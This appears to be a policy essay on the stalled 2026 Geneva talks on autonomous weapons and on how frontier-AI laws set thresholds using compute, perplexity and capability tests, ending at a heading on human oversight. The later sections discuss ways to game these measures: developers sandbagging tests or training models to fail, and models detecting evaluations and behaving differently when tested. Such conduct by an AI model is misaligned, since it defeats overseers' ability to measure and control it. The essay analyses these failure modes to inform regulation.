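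An open purpose test avoids both problems, but the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on a distinction that autonomous weapons lack. The convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for farming, medicine, research and protection against gas attacks, but never for poisoning people as a method of warfare. Most governments in the Geneva talks want to allow some autonomous attacks and restrict others, so proving that a drone has a military purpose doesn't determine whether it should be allowed. The drafter has to distinguish between military purposes that may look identical until the day of an attack.

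The check on types and quantities might transfer better. Suppose an army says that an operator approves every attack by its drones, but it buys launchers that release 200 drones at once and only five single-operator control stations, so each operator would have to supervise 40 drones. If the drones all reach their targets within a few minutes, nobody can seriously review each attack, and an inspector could work this out from purchase records without reading any code. An army could defeat the check by buying plenty of control stations and leaving them empty, so the inspector would also need to see training records and watch exercises. The OPCW has staff and a legal right of access for this kind of work, while the CCW has no inspectorate.

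## Why an agreed description did not start treaty negotiations

In September 2026, the expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons. For most of the talks, the lack of one had seemed a plausible reason why governments couldn't write a treaty. Ten weeks later, the convention's parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which had the power to open negotiations. The conference endorsed the group's text, including the description, but only extended the drafting work. The 2021 review conference, which had no agreed description to consider, had also only extended the talks, a result that Stop Killer Robots called "shockingly short" of what was needed.

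### Three plans for the next step

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest process. They proposed that the expert group negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions, and negotiators would have started from the September text.

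Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference's committee on the subject, released a slower plan on 23 October. It also aimed for a draft protocol but allowed 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be best because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, the paper also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the text by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

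| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Peru | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | First version of a non-binding text | End of 2029 | 30 |
| Mandate adopted in November | Instrument whose legal form is still open | 2028 | 20 |

The Peruvian and American plans would have used the same number of meeting days to reach a first draft, but the American plan would have spread those days over an extra year and produced a non-binding draft. The two governments therefore disagreed much more about whether the result should be legally binding than about how much work was left. The American point about speed is fair, since the protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force, but a government can abandon a non-binding text as quickly as it adopted it.

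Most governments favoured negotiations, though the number depends on what they were asked. On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution asking the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The year before, the General Assembly had asked only for work "with a view to future negotiations". But an instrument need not be binding, and the convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states don't belong to it.

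Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, but this count is uncertain because it is hard to say where some governments stood. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists France and Germany among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. Yet Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), also based on the Guardian, includes both countries among those that resisted a binding law.

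### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference, on Monday 16 November. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

Schialer's plan still had a clear majority early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates were also arguing over whether the new text should add rules or mostly clarify existing law.

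On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, although nobody seemed to know what that was. Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another:

1. a protocol
2. an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"
3. an instrument with binding and non-binding elements
4. at about 2:00, a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions"
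5. by 3:30, a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, without the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

The fourth version no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected even to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, and the conference adopted the weaker mandate.

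Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the pro-treaty group Lex International, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the United States looked for a text that everyone could accept. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States had already stated in writing that it opposed a binding text and had little need to obstruct the meeting while Russia was doing so.

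The new mandate gives the expert group ten days of meetings a year, starting on 1 March 2027. By 2028 the group has to write an instrument explaining which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states can carry them out. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Finally, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block that recommendation.

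Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

The earlier mandates partly support both views. In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate extended the group's task from measures to elements, and the new one extended it to a whole instrument, which is progress. But the parties are still asking the group to "elaborate", and they haven't agreed to negotiate.

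### "Shall", "must" and "should"

The question of legal force had come up in the expert group in September, over a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring autonomous weapons. The ICRC had listed the paragraph, number 34 in the July draft, among the prohibitions that states had to keep. The chair removed it on the morning of 3 September. According to the UN transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while a more permissive word such as "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". He added that the subject might return in future negotiations on an instrument.

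An arms sale shows why neither "should" nor "shall" worked. Suppose a company wants to export loitering munitions to a foreign army, and the company's government knows that the army will use them to attack civilians. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already forbids its members to authorise such a sale of missiles. For those members, "should refrain" would make a duty look optional. Russia never signed the treaty, and the United States signed but didn't ratify it. To them, "shall refrain" could look like an export rule they had declined to accept elsewhere.

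Elsewhere the report uses "must", which Türkiye reads as a reminder of duties each state already has. That word works as a compromise only where governments agree that the duty exists. The United States said on 3 September that the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear which statements were not legal principles. That is easier for attacks, which humanitarian law governs in detail, than for factories and exports, where states have signed different treaties. To choose between the three verbs, the group would have had to decide whether governments already had a duty, were accepting a new one or were only receiving advice.

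Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers, but none of them blocked the report over these points. The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". By September, Belgium was willing to treat the remaining text as a foundation.

France and Portugal asked others to be equally flexible and reminded the meeting that the text was not a treaty. Portugal's delegate said the group was "not codifying or developing new international law", which left "added room for flexibility". This helps explain why the group could agree on a description after so many years. Governments that opposed a treaty could accept the description because it did not yet commit them to anything.

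### What kept the parties from negotiating

The September agreement was therefore an imperfect test of whether missing definitions caused the deadlock. Negotiations did not start after governments agreed on a description, so missing definitions were not the only obstacle. But a government that accepts a description in a non-binding text might reopen it once duties depend on it, and could begin with the unresolved question about networks. Two review conferences are also a small sample, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine between them makes them harder to compare.

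The arguments over definitions seem to be more a result of the deadlock than its cause. Governments fought over "lethal" and "designed to" largely because they expected rules to follow from those words. According to the UN transcript, the American delegate said in September that a description had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was changing quickly. But the delegate also said the description needed to include neither too much nor too little "to achieve consensus", so the right scope depended partly on what governments would accept.

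Other negotiators have started without a definition. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to banning cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians, and only then worked out which munitions the ban would cover. They finished in 15 months. The states in Geneva could have done something similar in 2021 if all of them had wanted rules.

Military interest explains much of the resistance. The United States, Russia and Israel are all developing autonomous weapons, and all three voted against the UN resolution. But military interest doesn't always predict a government's position. China is developing them too, yet it abstained in that vote, and the Guardian listed it with Ukraine among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. A country at war may value limits on its enemy's drones more than complete freedom to use its own, at least if it thinks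 the enemy would comply.

Russia fought hard against negotiations even though it could have let other states negotiate a protocol and stayed out. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 17 of the convention's 128 parties had not joined the one on blinding lasers by May 2026. Russia most likely blocked negotiations because a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even in countries that never sign it, so a protocol would create a standard by which others could judge Russian weapons.

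The consensus rule turned this resistance into a deadlock. The General Assembly's committee and the review conference considered nearly the same question within three weeks of each other. The committee needed only a majority, and 163 states voted yes while five voted no. The proposal failed at the review conference, where any party could block it. The committee vote exaggerates support for a treaty, because a government risks little by voting for a recommendation. But a much smaller majority would have been enough at the conference if its rules had allowed a vote on the mandate.

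日本時事新聞 applies the usual defence of the rule to Japan, arguing that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The September report gives this view some support, because Russia and the United States accepted a description based on what a weapon can do. They might have ignored that description if other states had written it without them. The rule has not yet produced a limit that either country would have to observe against its will.

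Technical difficulty made a treaty harder to finish, but it was a weaker reason not to start negotiating one. France said several subjects still needed expert work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, and methods of testing. The United States also wanted more time on modifications and on how existing law applies. The seven states answered that negotiators could address such questions during the negotiations. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

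Distrust over verification could also have played a part, since an inspector can learn little from looking at a drone. But Russia, India and the United States did not mention it when they explained their positions to the preparatory meeting in September. The parties had also agreed to ban blinding lasers without any inspectors. Some governments may have had private doubts, but nothing they said in September suggests that verification was the main problem.

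Deliberate ambiguity about legal status kept the talks going but postponed the dispute. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called the 2023 mandate "a carefully crafted formula", and without that ambiguity there might be no agreed description. But the two sides still had not resolved the question of legal force when they arrived in November, and the new mandate postpones it again until 2028.

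### A treaty outside the convention

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, currently 65, convene a conference on a new protocol. The 66 parties that Stop Killer Robots counted as ready to negotiate would be just enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention, and states adopted the convention by consensus. Russia could therefore probably still block the protocol, even though it could not prevent the conference from meeting.

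The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines without banning them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, which they signed in December 1997. In November 2006 a review conference failed to open negotiations on cluster munitions, and Norway began a separate process that produced a treaty in May 2008. Both treaties came from conferences whose rules allowed votes, so no single government could block either treaty.

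The drawback is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine. The treaties may still have influenced countries outside them. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them, citing the political climate as one reason.

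That kind of pressure may be less effective against autonomous weapons. Many armies had alternatives to mines and cluster munitions, but a drone that can find its target after jamming has cut its radio link is hard to replace. Governments that feel threatened may also refuse to join a treaty, or leave it later, as several of Russia's neighbours did with the mine treaty.

Leaving Geneva would also lose the treaty some supporters, because states such as South Africa want to negotiate within the convention. Hesitant governments can also now argue that the expert group should be allowed to finish its work in 2028. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere, but a process that started now would probably attract fewer than the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted.

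Treaty supporters also have some power if they stay, because the consensus rule lets them block a text too. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol on cluster munitions within the convention. The protocol was weaker than the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and about 50 states refused to accept it. Treaty supporters could also refuse a non-binding text in 2028 if they thought it would make a later treaty harder to obtain. That would leave no text at all, so the threat is most useful if they have another forum ready.

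An outside treaty could still achieve a lot among its members. It could govern what their armies buy, what their companies export and how their forces operate alongside allies that haven't joined. Its negotiators could restore the paragraph on manufacture and transfer with the word "shall". They could also include the two bans that the Red Cross still seeks, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. They could copy the September description, which Russia and the United States have already accepted, so neither could easily complain that the treaty failed to define its subject.

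## Writing capability thresholds into frontier AI rules

Like the delegates in Geneva, lawmakers who write rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) must first say which systems the rules cover. The September 2026 description of autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon can do. Most AI laws instead rely on an easily measured proxy for what lawmakers care about. The usual proxy is the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

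### The numbers in the laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs to this class under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. That is hard for a lawyer to check, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

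A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of business users. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend to six.

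The United States had a similar arrangement for about 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the models it covered by capability. It applied to large models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It covered these models even if their developers had added safeguards that stopped users from reaching these abilities. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

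California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold and applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). All developers of these models must publish some information when they release one and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law after amendments agreed with the governor.

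| Rule | Training operations | Other tests | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Commission may designate models below the line | Delegated act by the Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | New legislation, after yearly official advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | New legislation |
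| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Capability definition behind the number | Decision by the Commerce Department |

The revenue test measures which developers can afford a compliance department. It doesn't measure danger, since a model is equally capable whether its owner earns $50 million or $5 billion. Considering what developers can afford is legitimate, but a drafter should separate it from the question of risk, as California partly does by leaving incident reporting in place for smaller developers.

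### Working out a model's training compute

Developers can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

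Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, floating-point operations. This is more than three times the EU's threshold and just over a third of California's, so the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU's rules but would not count as a frontier model under California's. To reach California's threshold by pretraining alone, the company would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

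The estimate depends on how many parameters the model activates for each token, which the headline numbers don't include. Many large models activate only some of their parameters at a time. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, well below both thresholds, although the company could still truthfully advertise a 400-billion-parameter model.

Later training can instead push a model over a threshold. If the company used another 6.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the original model would exceed California's threshold even if its size and training text stayed the same. An auditor therefore needs records of the whole development process, not just the first training run.

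Even so, compute is convenient to regulate. A company has to reserve its chips months in advance, so it usually knows before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. The AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, so they can do this before the model exists, without arguing about what it can do.

### What the count leaves out

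In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Under a recital in the AI Act, the compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 in all, which brings the total to about half of the threshold. The recital doesn't mention the teacher's own training. The student could therefore inherit most of a dangerous ability and still fall below the threshold.

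New York's legislators noticed this problem, and the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The student model in this example would probably cost $1 million to $2 million to train at ordinary chip rental prices, so whether the clause covered it would have depended on whether the teacher model's computing counted too.

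The laws also leave out computation used after training. Users can often get a much better answer by letting a model reason for hours instead of seconds, try several approaches and check the results. Lawmakers who set thresholds by training computation alone therefore classify a model that answers immediately the same way as one that works on a problem overnight.

More efficient training also gradually weakens the link between the number of operations used to train a model and its ability. If engineers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. Budgets grow too, so more models with ordinary abilities cross the threshold. The threshold then misses capable models from efficient developers and covers ordinary models from wasteful ones. Lowering it would catch more of the capable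 models but also more of the ordinary ones, and raising it would do the reverse. The American limits on computer exports in the 1990s had the same problem.

### Companies that set their own capability lines

The American state laws use compute to determine which companies have duties, but let those companies set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer for breaking that framework.

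OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, "High" and "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against "hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

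These are direct tests of capability, and nearly every phrase leaves room for judgement. "Many" has no set number, and security engineers can disagree about which networks count as hardened. A company must also decide what to do when the evidence is incomplete. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, so it tightened security and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that by early September OpenAI had concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

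*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. Both routes to Critical require protected targets, so a strict reader could have used this finding to argue that OpenAI had classified its model too high.

Stronger evidence came on 1 December from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2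 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met its Critical threshold.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the label implies. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are good evidence that the model can beat this network at least three times in four. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, and the first route to Critical refers to many real systems. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, had nobody defending the network and accidentally gave the models some extra starting access. Switching off the safeguards makes sense when testing what a model can do, because an attacker may find a way around them or steal the model. The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a well-run company might notice an intruder within 15 hours.

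AISI therefore confirmed a judgement OpenAI had already made about its own model, using a threshold OpenAI had written. Nobody outside the company had decided what should follow. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the higher classification before the outside evidence was complete. But a company with weaker finances, or one whose rival was about to release a product, might wait for proof, and under its own framework it could argue that "many" systems means more than the testers had tried.

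Outside access doesn't fully solve this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes an unusually close look at how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but a regulator reading the report would still have to take the crucial steps in its reasoning on trust.

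### How quickly a capability line ages

A capability threshold can also lose its meaning because models pass it so soon. METR measures progress with the *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks.

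If that rate continues, the time until models reach a given line is

months = doubling time × log₂(line ÷ today's level)

A threshold set at four times today's level is two doublings away, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in 7.2 months. The table compares this pace with METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, cited in *METR Time Horizons*.

| Where the line is set | Task length | Reached at 3.6 months per doubling | Reached at 7 months per doubling |
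|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's level | 108 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 270 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 2,700 hours | 2 years | Nearly 4 years |
| 1,000 times | 27,000 hours | 3 years | Nearly 6 years |

Lawmakers rarely finish a bill in seven months. Even the Commission's faster procedure can include a six-month wait for objections, during which the horizon would roughly triple. A drafter who wants a threshold to last three years would have to set it at tasks that take a person more than 13 years of full-time work, and nobody could compare a model with a human on tasks that long.

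The forecast is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though a doubling every 3.6 months matches the tenfold yearly growth it described early in 2026. Progress may also differ between subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on them. Models might therefore quickly cross a threshold based on software tasks while the ability the rule is meant to restrict, such as planning a biological attack, improves at a different rate.

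Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to calculations like these. He argues that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. He is right that "four times as capable" has no clear meaning apart from the hours. But a rule with a single threshold only needs testers to agree which models are above it, so the objection matters more for plans with a series of evenly spaced limits.

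A threshold for extra duties exists so that the duties start when models reach it, so crossing it isn't always a failure. Ageing is a problem when lawmakers meant the threshold to single out a few exceptional models, and soon every competent developer has a model that reaches it. The AI Act's definition avoids this by comparing models with the most advanced ones, so its threshold moves with them. But a dangerous model could drop out of the definition simply because newer ones are more dangerous.

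Tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A rule that named the original version could not distinguish this model from a stronger successor, and a rule that named the rebuilt version would need someone to rebuild the test every few months.

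Timing specialists becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. At 108 hours per task, the timing would take 10,800 hours, and models might reach the threshold before the specialists finished.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

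In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a closer proxy for ability than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

During pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a text. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its *loss* on that token is −ln *p*, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Developers average the loss over a large sample, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. An average loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of about 2.7, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1.

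KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

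He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Drafters would still have to settle nearly all of the rule's content.

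The measure remains useful after models can answer every question on an exam, and it isn't tied to one profession's tasks. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute for this reason.

### Kaplan's reply

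Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the loss by changing their training or the evaluation format. And a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

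His figures make the first point well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them beside each model's score on Anthropic's capability index, where higher is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A legal limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that the gap between GPT-4o and o1 opened after pretraining. thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

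A cap could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under one. He studied 19 reasoning models with published parameters and predicted each model's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warns that it may not carry over. One reason to expect a smaller slowdown is that companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their money and best people to work the cap didn't cover.

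A lower loss doesn't even guarantee better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent every time, so it gets all 100 right, with a loss of 0.60. The second gives each answer it chooses a probability of 95 per cent and gets ten wrong, but its loss is only 0.35.

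Comparing companies is harder still. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range Pachocki flagged. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, and OpenAI employees quickly said such adjustments were easy. But Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. A common limit would need a common test text that no company could train on or prepare for.

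Companies want good scores on benchmarks, but under a cap they would want worse ones. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could otherwise be very capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a model that was slightly bad at predicting comments in source code. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures but accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

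### When to use a proxy and when to test

The available measures have different weaknesses, so the choice depends on what a rule uses them for.

| Measure | Known before training? | Who can check it | Link to danger | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | An auditor with computing records | Loose, and weaker over time | Distil a larger model, or spend more at run time |
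| Perplexity | Roughly, from smaller models | Anyone with access to the model and fresh text | Closer, but excludes later training | Weaken the model on the test text |
| Capability test | No | Skilled testers with full access | Closest | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to fail |

Certainty matters most where a rule imposes automatic consequences. A company needs to know in advance whether it has to notify the government, and a court needs something it can verify. A compute threshold meets both needs well, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, because a company can stay below it without making its model safer, and a harmless model may exceed it.

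The relevance of the evidence matters more when the consequence is severe. If a regulator wants to delay a release because a model can attack hospitals' computers, it should have evidence that the model can attack well-protected computers. AISI's test provides some of that evidence, but a count of 10^26 operations or a loss of 0.70 would not. The weapons talks took a similar approach when the chair kept the test of what a weapon can do.

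Developers can still game direct tests by running them with poor tools or too little time, and the low score will look genuine. AISI's median run of 15.4 hours suggests how much a short time limit could hide. Pachocki expects models to become better at detecting when they are being evaluated, so a model might behave differently in a test even if its developer didn't intend it. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, since it may mean that the model couldn't do it, that the tester didn't try hard enough, or that the model didn't use its full ability.

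This asymmetry favours using compute first and testing second. A compute threshold can determine which developers must submit to testing, if it is low enough to catch most dangerous models and some harmless ones. Testers can then decide which models warrant the heavier duties. Putting the developers of some harmless models through an evaluation is tolerable, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not be evaluated at all. That gap is a reason to keep something like the Commission's power to designate a model on other evidence, especially for distilled models.

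Kaplan's alternative also uses several measures. He would track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how far AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how the company allocates its computing power, and says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Several measures are harder to game than one. But they can conflict, and a company will prefer the one that lets it continue, so somebody has to decide beforehand which measure prevails.

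Even the best testers can't test a model directly until a company has trained it. By the time OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be Critical, its staff were already using the model in internal work, some of which OpenAI then had to pause. Even if loss makes a bad limit, Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Rules could require a developer to submit that forecast, along with its planned number of operations, before training starts, when changing the plan is still relatively cheap.

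## Writing human oversight into AI rules

Laws on AI often require a person to oversee the system. Legislators wrote most of these duties with hiring, lending and policing in mind, but they had the same trouble defining human control as the delegates in Geneva, who took 13 years to get from "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment". A drafter can specify who must oversee the system, what power that person has, when to use it and what result it should produce, but few laws specify all four.

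### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

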